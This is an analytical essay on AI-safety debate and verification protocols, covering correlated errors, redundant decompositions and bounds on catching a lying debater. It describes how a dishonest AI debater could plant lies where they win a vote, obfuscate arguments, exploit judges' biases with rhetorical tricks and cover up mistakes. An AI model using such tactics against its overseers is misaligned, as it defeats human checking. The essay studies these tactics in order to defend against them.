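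Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced roughly 125. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The preliminary analysis found common faults only between versions from different universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. For example, some programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle between them, but forgot that the angle can be zero as well as 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

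Two decompositions with no common author or premise can still fail together more often than their average error rates suggest, because the chance of error varies from claim to claim. If each decomposition has a 1% chance of error on half of all claims and a 9% chance on the other half, its average error rate is 5%. Two such decompositions that fail independently on any given claim fail together on 0.41% of all claims, rather than the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the averages.

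A majority vote among all 27 versions would still have been right on all one million tests, because at most eight versions failed on any one of them. The shared faults affected only some versions, which is a milder problem than a common cause that makes every version fail. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, and they limited the result to this one program. Some proponents of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

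### Safety arguments with several legs

Safety engineers also use redundancy in arguments. An argument that a reactor's shutdown software is reliable may have one "leg" based on testing and another based on a mathematical proof, which is similar to a claim with two redundant decompositions. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, call two legs independent if each alone gives 90% confidence in a claim and both together give 99%. They doubt that real legs would often meet this standard.

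In one of their examples, both legs use statistical tests. Each leg supports the claim with 90% confidence if its assumptions hold, and there is a 10% chance that they don't. If the claim is treated as false whenever a leg's assumptions are false, one leg alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. The value of the second leg depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
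|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |

These figures are deliberately cautious, because they give two sound legs no more weight than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain and the assumptions failed independently, confidence would rise to 97.2%. But Bloomfield and Littlewood expected some dependence. Tests that turn out not to represent real use suggest that the engineers don't understand the system well, which is also a reason to distrust the specification behind the proof.

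A second leg can weaken an argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a testing leg and a proof leg that both depend on the specification being right. In a fairly plausible case, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other cases, a fully successful second leg lowered confidence. This could happen if, for example, a wrong specification were easier to satisfy than a right one. A successful proof would then make it more likely that the specification is wrong and that the tests recorded passes they shouldn't have. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether this occurs when real experts judge real systems.

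More recent guidance treats independence as a claim that needs its own support. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which testing provides 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code provides 90%. If the two are independent, their doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the two are adequately diverse and independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the confidence from testing alone.

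That seems too harsh if dependence is the only worry. When one leg repeats part of the other, the pair is still as good as the better leg. An assessor who gives 0.9 probability to the legs being independent could count on 99.5% in that case and 95% otherwise, which averages to about 99%. A false assumption that undermines both legs is more serious, because then the assessor can't rely on either one.

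### Errors that language models share

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made it cheap and that people have started experimenting with the idea again. A model can also write redundant decompositions for little money, but even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

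Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *n* voters with average correlation *φ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*).

For the nine judges this comes to 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Some of this may reflect the task, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people chose, and people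 disagreed on many items.

Other tasks show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

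Using better models may not stop separate decompositions from failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or underlying architecture.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they err on a fraction *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

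*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

If two checkers each err 5% of the time, an error correlation of 0.2 raises the rate at which both err together from 0.25% to 1.2%. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The individual error rates matter about as much as the correlation, so replacing a checker with one that is less similar to the other but also less accurate can cancel the benefit.

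Correlations between pairs also don't fully determine how often a vote will be wrong. In two sets of three decompositions, each decomposition could err 10% of the time and each pair could err together 2% of the time, yet all three could err together more often in one set than in the other.

| | All three err | Exactly two err | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Second set | 0% | 6% | 6% |

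The pairwise correlations are identical, but the majority is wrong three times as often in the second set. If any one decomposition is enough to establish a claim, the second set never rejects a true claim, while the first does 2% of the time.

The rate at which all attempts fail at once therefore has to be measured directly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, did this for 67 models. All of them failed on 5.2% of the competition mathematics problems, 7.9% of the coding tasks and 12.7% of the graduate-level science questions, which were asked without answer options. Neither voting among the models nor choosing one of them can give a correct answer to those questions. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of only 2.3% for the mathematics problems. However, the 5.2% figure is based on 17 problems, and a wrong answer key or a grading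 mistake would look the same as a failure by all 67 models.

All of these studies gave several models the same question. Two decompositions of a claim contain different questions, which should make their errors overlap less, but the same model often writes both, which should make their errors overlap more. The measurements make independence a poor default assumption, but they don't show how much the errors would overlap in a debate.

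### Many studies, one assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this worry to AI systems that do safety research. They imagine an AI system writing ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. All ten may assume the same theory of how such systems behave, even though they look like separate reasons for confidence.

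Suppose ten papers rely on the same theory and, if it is right, each paper's result is twice as likely for a safe successor as for an unsafe one. If the papers are otherwise independent, together they turn even odds into 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case an unsafe successor would be just as likely as a safe one to produce these results. The odds drop to about 10 to 1, and a hundred more papers of the same kind would hardly change them. Checking the papers one at a time won't reveal the problem, because each can be sound if the theory is right.

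Bowkis and colleagues trace such dependence to the research process, the human reviewers and the AI systems, which share training data and methods. Some links are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others involve a whole group of papers and can't be found by comparing any two of them. Links can also appear suddenly when a new system gains an ability that the earlier work had ruled out.

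Debate arguably has no satisfactory way of handling pieces of evidence that share an assumption. It breaks a claim into a deductive argument, where the verdicts on the subclaims combine by a fixed rule. An overall judgment of safety, however, has to combine probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on what the pieces of evidence share. One could make "these ten papers don't depend on a common assumption" a subclaim, so that the opposing debater can attack it. But then that debater has to find the assumption, and the judge has to understand why it matters.

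Training may also make shared errors harder to see. When systems learn from human approval, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors cluster where the judge is weakest.

### When the judge is the common cause

If one judge reads every decomposition, her biases affect all of them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters can exploit such biases. They generated short debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early framing, slipping in a fallacy, adding jargon or padding its argument.

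Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (*p* = 0.002), whether or not that side was right. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, though all four estimated effects were in the same direction. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one of six language models, so 8.6 points is not an estimate of the effect in an average debate. They also told models to use the tricks, and did not test whether models would learn them in training.

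Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence of a bias because the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

Still, the main result means that a debater can predict the direction of a judge's errors, so Alice can use the same trick in every decomposition. Giving the judge more time may not help. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

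Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed in May 2025 a way for debate to tolerate some systematic errors. It lets Bob overrule the judge within limits:

1. Bob chooses a rule that flags certain questions.
2. Whenever the debate puts a flagged question to the judge, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes.
3. The rule may flag at most a small fraction *ε* of questions drawn from an agreed distribution.

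If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument holds up no matter which answers within this limit are wrong. An argument that depends on one leaf fails because Bob flags that leaf, so Alice has a reason to offer decompositions that rely on different leaves. Bob's rule for rejecting questions would be too long to write down, so a saved copy of Bob replaces it and indicates whether he would reject a given question. The judge can test the copy on random questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many.

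The proposal depends on an assumption about which questions the judge gets wrong. It could measure *ε*, the judge's error rate, on the questions people ordinarily get. If there are a million of those and *ε* is 1%, Bob can flag 10,000 questions. These could include every question relevant to the claim, and Alice would then lose no matter how many decompositions she has. Trained debaters may also lead the judge to strange questions that people rarely encounter. In that case, the judge's error rate on ordinary questions would be weak evidence of her reliability in the debate.

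The other option is to measure *ε* against the questions that come up in debates. The earlier tree has three decompositions per claim, three subclaims in each and a majority vote at every node. With three levels, it has 729 leaves, and 1% of them is about seven. To overturn a true claim at the top, Bob needs one wrong subclaim in two of the three decompositions, and the same again at each level below, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 wrong leaves. That is one more than seven, so Alice's argument just survives. With four levels, her argument fails, because 16 well-placed wrong leaves out of 6,561, or 0.24%, can overturn the claim even though the tree almost eliminates random errors.

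Choosing *ε* is difficult because debate is meant for questions that nobody knows the right answers to. Designers can get a rough estimate by comparing the judge's answers with those of a larger team of experts with more time, if such a team can give better answers. Otherwise they could raise *ε* until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it slightly, but that value would reflect how much error debate can tolerate rather than how often the judge is wrong.

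## Does redundancy make a planted error easier to find?

A few wrong leaves in the right places can overturn a claim even in a tree that takes a majority vote at every node. Accidental mistakes almost never form such a pattern, but Alice can choose where to lie. Redundancy protects against her only if it helps Bob find one of her lies. In an obfuscated argument, Bob can't recognise the false subclaim even when he examines it, so he needs a way to win without knowing which subclaim is false.

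### Probabilities instead of a single challenge

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed such a method, *prover-estimator debate*, in June 2025. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to pick the false one.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice offers a list of subclaims. Bob gives each a probability, which may depend on how the earlier ones on the list turn out.
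3. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is furthest off and says whether his figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim until they reach a leaf, where the judge's verdict shows how far off Bob was.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's probability for a claim disagrees with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply and she called the direction correctly. If she called it wrongly, she loses points. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so a late gain outweighs all earlier losses.

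Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can assign each subclaim a 90% probability, so that his figures together imply that exactly one is false. This fits his view that the original claim is false, so Alice gains nothing by comparing that view with his figures for the subclaims. She also can't exploit the flaw, because she doesn't know where it is. The subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, he is about one point off in the next round.

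But a dishonest Bob can use the same figures. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on ten subclaims, all true. Bob says the claim is false and again gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only ten percentage points off on any subclaim, or one point if there are a hundred of them. An honest Alice then earns little more than a dishonest one would.

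The protocol therefore needs *stable* decompositions, in which small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause only small errors in the claim's probability. A conjunctive argument with many steps is not stable, but an argument may be stable if its claim holds as long as enough of the evidence holds.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved two guarantees. First, if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her decompositions are stable, she can secure a certain minimum score whatever Bob does. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average score to roughly that minimum times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob's reply needs only moderately more computation than Alice's strategy. The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so unstable arguments make the method less useful without making it less safe.

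Both guarantees concern averages over many questions, not individual questions. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the strategy some other way. Guan and Hou (2026) tried such training with small language models in *When Debate Fails*. Bob's estimates did not reliably improve, and Alice's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, so the experiment never reached the stage of testing obfuscation.

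Barnes admired the proofs but didn't think they should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The problem from 2020 was to distinguish honest arguments that are long and fragile from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge could always have refused to trust any argument that might be obfuscated, and prover-estimator debate in effect gives up on unstable arguments too, so in Barnes's view it doesn't solve the original examples. A better protocol would also accept fragile arguments if the debaters could quickly tell which branch a flaw is in. One objection is that many people thought obfuscation threatened safety, and it is news to them that it only reduces usefulness.

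### How many lies does a false verdict need?

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. It sets a limit on an argument's sensitivity, formally defined as fractional block sensitivity and written here as *ρ*.

Alice offers *q* subclaims and gives a verdict of true or false on each. A set *B* of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing her verdicts on exactly those subclaims would reverse the verdict on the claim. Each sensitive block has a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> of zero or more, and the weights of all the blocks containing any one subclaim must add up to at most 1. The largest total weight possible under this limit is *ρ*. Roughly, *ρ* counts the separate places in the argument where a set of lies could change the outcome.

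The definition is a linear program, and every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem with the same optimum. In the dual, Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of zero or more, so that the weights within every sensitive block add up to at least 1. He wants the smallest total

*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub> + … + *t*<sub>*q*</sub>,

and this smallest total is also *ρ*.

For example, suppose a claim has three supports, a majority of which must hold, and Alice says that all three do. Any two supports form a sensitive block, and so do all three. In the first problem, putting a weight of 1/2 on each of the three pairs uses up every support's allowance and gives a total of 1.5. In the second, putting a weight of 1/2 on each support gives every pair a weight of exactly 1, and the total is also 1.5. Since the two totals agree, neither can be improved, and *ρ* is 1.5.

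Bob can use the dual weights to decide where to look for the error. If he picks a subclaim at random in proportion to its weight, he hits any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Here he picks each support with probability 1/3. If the claim is false, at least two of the three supports are false, so he picks a false one with probability at least 2/3, which is 1/*ρ* for *ρ* = 1.5.

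When the subclaims that Alice calls true all play the same role, *ρ* is their number divided by the smallest number of lies that could produce a false verdict. This ratio can vary widely, as in the example of a claim that depends on what most published papers say. With 99 papers, a majority is 50. If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to produce a false verdict, so *ρ* is 50. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she has lied about at least 17, and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give 4 for a claimed two-thirds majority, which is the value *ρ* approaches as the number of papers grows.

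| Papers claimed in favour, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the claim is false | *ρ* | Bob's chance of picking a lie | Chance over three such levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 1 in 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% | 1 in 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 1 in 8 |

A conjunction of *q* subclaims has a *ρ* of *q*, because a lie about any one subclaim is enough to change the result. Its sensitivity is as high as possible, and Bob can do no better than pick a subclaim at random.

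### Catching a lie without recognising it

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregation rule, the depth *d* and a limit on *ρ*. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and states a verdict on each. Under the aggregation rule, these verdicts must produce the answer she is defending. If they don't, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual problem for her verdicts. If *ρ* is above the limit, she loses.
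3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to its dual weight, and Alice has to defend her verdict on it at the next level.

When the debate reaches a leaf, the judge decides it. Alice wins if her verdict matches the judge's. Otherwise Bob wins. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he never has to know whether a subclaim is true.

To see why this works, suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer. Compare her verdicts on the subclaims with the correct ones. At least one must differ, because correct verdicts would have produced the correct answer. Reversing exactly the ones that differ turns her list into the correct list and her answer into the opposite one. So her lies form a sensitive block, even if she doesn't know which of her verdicts are lies. The dual weights of that block add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most *ρ*, and Bob therefore picks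 one of the lies with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Alice is then defending a wrong answer again, one level further down. After *d* levels, she still holds a wrong answer or has already lost with probability at least

1/*ρ* × 1/*ρ* × … × 1/*ρ* = *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>.

With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, this chance is 1 in 64, however well she has hidden the flaw. If each claim rested on 99 papers, a full search would cover 99<sup>3</sup>, or almost a million, leaves. One debate is unlikely to expose the flaw, but the debaters can repeat it with fresh random choices. An honest Alice who knows all the answers and has a decomposition within the limit wins every time, so a single defeat is enough to expose a dishonest one. Running about 190 debates gives a 95% chance of catching a dishonest Alice.

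This guarantee covers each individual question, unlike the guarantees for prover-estimator debate. Bob also doesn't need to tailor his reply to Alice's strategy, because the same method works against any strategy she uses. Following the protocol honestly is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

### Why random checks can't do much better

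Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can find the lie with fewer checks if it learns about human judgment only by asking. This holds even if Bob and the judge act as one honest checker who sees the whole tree, chooses each question based on earlier answers and can talk to Alice without limit.

A checker who looks at *m* leaves to judge a true claim will rarely visit some of them. If *ρ* is at least some fixed value at every node, the sensitivity of the whole tree is at least that value to the power *d*, so there is a sensitive block of leaves that he has at most an *m*/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> chance of touching. If the correct answers on that block were reversed, the claim would be false, but he would see no difference until he touched the block. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, he needs at least 0.9 × *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> judgments. For a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, that means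 58, compared with about 190 for repeated debates.

The bound counts every time Bob or the judge consults human judgment. If Bob could work through the entire tree himself, he could point to the false leaf and the judge would have to decide only that one. The bound also assumes that every leaf is a different question. The department and quarter tables of the town's accounts violate this assumption, since the same sixteen look-ups settle both.

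### Repeating each step makes the search harder

Redundant decompositions don't make a fragile argument less sensitive under the definition of *ρ*. Li and colleagues don't discuss this case, and the figures below are calculations from their definition.

If a conjunctive argument has ten steps, *ρ* is 10. To make the argument more robust, Alice gives three separate supports for each step and says that all thirty hold. Each step needs a majority of its supports to hold, so she now has to tell two lies instead of one to pass off a false step as true. But Bob now has to choose among thirty supports instead of ten steps, so his chance of picking a lie at random falls from 1 in 10 to 2 in 30, and *ρ* rises to 15. For an argument with *m* steps, *ρ* rises from *m* to 1.5*m*.

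| Supports for each of ten steps | Supports in total | Fewest lies that hide a false step | *ρ* | Bob's chance of picking a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Three, any one suffices | 30 | 3 | 10 | 10% |
| Three, a majority must hold | 30 | 2 | 15 | 6.7% |
| Three, all must hold | 30 | 1 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Nine, a majority must hold | 90 | 5 | 18 | 5.6% |

Tripling the number of supports only doubles the number of lies. As the number of supports per step grows, *ρ* approaches 20. The "any one suffices" rule, which did worst when Bob sometimes overlooked flaws, does best here because Alice must lie about every support of the false step. But it still does only as well as the argument without redundancy.

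No other rule for combining the supports of a step can get *ρ* below 10 either. Any rule that can be flipped has a sensitivity of at least 1, because one can put a weight of 1 on a single sensitive block. In a conjunction the sensitivities of the steps add up, so ten steps with separate supports have a total sensitivity of at least 10. Voting at the root doesn't help, because three complete ten-step arguments under a majority rule contain thirty steps, and Alice needs one lie in each of two arguments, which is again 2 in 30.

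Redundancy reduces Bob's chance of reaching a planted error more as the tree gets deeper. In the five-level tree with three subclaims per claim, taking a majority of three decompositions at every node nearly eliminated wrong verdicts from accidental errors. The same change cuts Bob's chance of reaching a planted error from 1 in 243 to 1 in 1,845, because Alice needs 32 lies instead of one but the tree has 59,049 leaves instead of 243. A majority usually outvotes accidental mistakes because they are scattered, whereas Alice can concentrate her lies where they win the vote.

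A more hopeful result about prover-estimator debate has the same weakness. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used majority votes, as von Neumann did, to show that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each judgment. The proof assumes that errors affect the pieces of evidence independently, and they caution that questions to the judge can't establish this. The definition of *ρ* instead allows for the worst arrangement of errors.

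The extra lies do help if Bob can recognise a lie when he sees one. Suppose he reads every support and spots any given lie half the time. If he misses lies independently, he catches at least one of two with probability 75% and at least one of five with probability 97%. But if he misses one because he doesn't understand the physics, he will probably miss the others for the same reason.

In an obfuscated argument, Bob learns nothing from reading the supports. The ten-level implication tree had one false leaf among 1,024. If Alice gives each leaf three supports that Bob can't assess, and two of the three under the false leaf are false, redundancy makes the flaw harder to find, because a random support is false with probability 1 in 1,536, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a random leaf.

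### Arguments that survive false parts

An argument does lower *ρ* if its conclusion still holds when many of its parts are false. Suppose a claim has ten lines of evidence and is true exactly when at least seven of them hold. If the claim is false but Alice says all ten hold, she has told at least four lies, so *ρ* is 2.5 instead of 10. Over five levels, Bob's chance of reaching a lie is then 1 in 98, compared with 1 in 100,000 for conjunctions of ten.

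Alice can't just declare a lenient rule, however, because a mathematical proof with only seven valid steps out of ten is not valid. One wrong line may likewise crash a program, though the conclusion of a medical literature review may well hold without three of its studies. How low *ρ* can be depends largely on the subject of the argument, and the debaters can only look for the most error-tolerant argument that exists.

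Li and colleagues consider the limit on *ρ* natural, because an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step and collapses if one judgment is off deserves suspicion anyway. That seems like a good reason for caution, but a fragile argument can still be correct. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had dozens of steps that all had to hold, and a strict limit would rule them out along with the dishonest ones.

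### Spot checks with one AI system

If an argument tolerates many false parts, Bob may not be needed. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a checker who faces a single AI system, the *prover*. They worry that debate requires two equally able systems, one of them honest, and that real systems may not meet this condition.

Chen and colleagues call a long computation that consults human judgment many times *robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the human answers are wrong. To report a false result from a robust computation, a prover must falsify more than that fraction of the answers. If *ε* is 5%, a checker who puts 59 randomly chosen questions to real people then has a 95% chance of exposing at least one false answer. The number of checks needed depends on *ε*, not on how many judgments the computation uses.

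According to Li and colleagues' comparison, a robust computation, meaning one that tolerates a fraction *ε* of wrong answers, has a *ρ* of at most about 1/*ε*. A computation can also have a low *ρ* without being robust, because Bob may check some subclaims more often than others. Suppose a claim requires one premise to be true and a majority of 99 papers to be in favour, and Alice says all 99 are. One lie about the premise flips the verdict, and a checker who picks evenly among the hundred subclaims finds it 1% of the time. Yet *ρ* is only about 3, because Bob can devote a third of his checks to the premise and the rest to the papers.

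#### Holding the prover to its answers

Spot checks work only if the prover can't change its account of the computation after learning what the checker will look at. A person can confirm the answer to a question, but the checker also needs to know that the question really came up at that point in the computation. Later questions often depend on earlier answers. For example, someone reviewing a contract may ask about the penalty clause only after deciding that the contract allows late delivery. If the account weren't fixed, a dishonest prover could invent a different history of questions and answers to suit each check.

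Chen and colleagues prevent this with *checksums*, short strings that the prover computes from its full lists of questions and answers and sends before the checking starts. A toy version for yes-or-no answers adds up the positions of all the yeses. If the true answers to six questions are yes at positions 1, 3 and 4, the checksum is 8. Suppose the prover may deviate from the truth in at most one place:

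| Answer changed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 14 |

All seven checksums differ. A prover that has sent 10 can't later switch from the list with a lie at position 2 to another nearby list. It could still switch to a list further from the truth, such as yes at positions 4 and 6 only. The real protocol therefore uses longer checksums, based on error-correcting codes, which distinguish lists with many changes. The protocol works through the questions in layers, each depending only on earlier ones, and the prover has to prove at each layer that its answers match the checksums. The checksum keeps the prover from changing the list while the checker tests random entries, but it doesn't show that the list is correct.

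A second version replaces the checksums with a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list. It needs only about 1/*ε* human judgments in total, whereas the first version needs that many for each layer. But it is secure only against a prover who lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

#### Where the robustness comes from

Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects the result from people's occasional mistakes. Against a lying prover, the same arithmetic applies as with repeated steps in a debate. One of their motivating examples is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 2,000 passages, the prover can hide a bad passage with one false answer, and checking one answer at random has a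 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. With three people per passage, the prover has to misreport two answers out of 6,000, and the chance falls to 1 in 3,000. The contract needs a different standard of success rather than more answers per passage.

For computations that aren't robust, Chen and colleagues cite an impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the computation's output depends on every answer, and the answers are as unpredictable as coin flips, a checker with one prover has to verify them all, because nothing the prover says about the other questions reveals whether a given answer is right.

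### Human judgment as a black box

These limits all rest on treating human judgment as a black box, or *oracle*. The debaters and judge can ask it questions and see the answers, but they can't inspect how it produces them. Computer scientists say that a proof method *relativizes* if it still works when everyone involved can query an arbitrary oracle. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute thinks a proof method must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because nobody can write down human judgment as a program or a formula.

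The requirement rules out some of the most powerful known methods. A classic theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker about a very large class of computations, including ones where every step matters. But the proof doesn't relativize, because it needs the computation in explicit form to rewrite it with polynomials. The 2018 debate result does relativize, so the computation can consult people, but it requires a second, opposing debater.

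Polynomials make a lie easier to find because changing one value forces changes almost everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree in at most three places, so if a prover commits to a false one over 1,009 possible inputs, checking a single random input exposes it at least 99.7% of the time. Repeated steps lack this kind of redundancy. Each of Alice's supports concerns one step, so a lie about one step leaves all the others unchanged.

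Chen and colleagues use this to build a second kind of protocol for oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The protocol works even if the computation isn't robust, and the checker consults the oracle only once. They note that a standard construction can extend any database to such a polynomial. Human judgment has no obvious equivalent, because the extension would assign answers to inputs that correspond to no meaningful question, and no person could supply those answers.

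The black-box model makes a protocol's task easier by assuming that the judge's answer at a leaf is correct. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that in some cases where debaters have to learn from the judge's verdicts, each wrong verdict can lead them to make several mistakes. The model also makes the task harder than it really is, because it assumes nothing about how the judge's answers to different questions are related. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could beat their bound under a weaker assumption than full access to the judge's reasoning.

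## Can an honest debater repair a mistaken subclaim?

A debater can lose because of one false subclaim even when her main claim is true without it. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 papers support her conclusion, and lists 66 of them. She is wrong about six. The other 60 are ten more than she needs, so her claim is still true. But if Bob picks one of the six, the rest of the debate is about that paper alone, and Alice loses. If he picks at random, this happens 9% of the time.

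Li and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice a win only if she gives the right verdict on every subclaim. Their rules also give her a reason to hide a mistake. When Bob picks a subclaim she got wrong, she has to break it down, and the true verdicts on its parts don't produce the verdict she stated. She loses immediately if she gives the true verdicts, but if she makes up a false one to fit, Bob may not pick it. With three levels to go and a sensitivity *ρ* of 4, a cover-up could succeed up to 63 times in 64.

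Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI had a related worry about their rule that judges should assume at least one debater never lies. They feared that judges would reward only complete honesty and not a debater who was merely less dishonest, which could make honest play hard to learn in training.

Alice can *correct* an error by removing the false subclaim and showing that the rest of her argument still supports the conclusion. Or she can *escape* it by winning with the false subclaim still in the argument. A dishonest Alice can escape too, but she can't correct all her errors and keep her conclusion, because correct verdicts on all the subclaims would produce the correct answer.

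### How few mistakes an honest debater can afford

Let *e* be the chance, at any one level, that Bob picks a subclaim on which an honest Alice is wrong. Over *d* levels, she loses at most about *d* × *e* of her debates. A dishonest Alice is certain to lose only *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup> of hers. The judge can be sure of telling them apart by their losses only if the first number is smaller than the second. For a *ρ* of 4, this gives the following limits:

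| Levels | Share of debates a dishonest Alice is sure to lose | *e* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 0.52% |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 0.10% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.02% |

At five levels, an honest Alice who is wrong 1% of the time could lose nearly 5% of her debates, about fifty times the minimum loss rate for a liar. Both rates are worst cases, since many liars will lose more often than the minimum and an honest Alice may win even after Bob picks one of her mistakes. But the judge can't tell from the guarantee alone whether Alice is honest or lying.

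### Allowing some losses

The judge can repeat the debate with fresh random picks and reject Alice only if she loses too often. Suppose *ρ* is 4, the tree has three levels, and an honest Alice is wrong 0.1% of the time at each level. She loses at most 0.3% of her debates, while a dishonest Alice loses at least 1.6%. If the judge runs 590 debates and rejects Alice after five losses, the judge wrongly rejects an honest Alice at most about 3% of the time and accepts a dishonest one at most about 5% of the time. If honest debaters made no mistakes, 190 debates would be enough, and the judge could reject Alice after a single loss.

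A dishonest Alice can now lose four times without penalty. If honest debaters are wrong 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, they may lose up to 3% of their debates, and no threshold is guaranteed to separate them from dishonest debaters.

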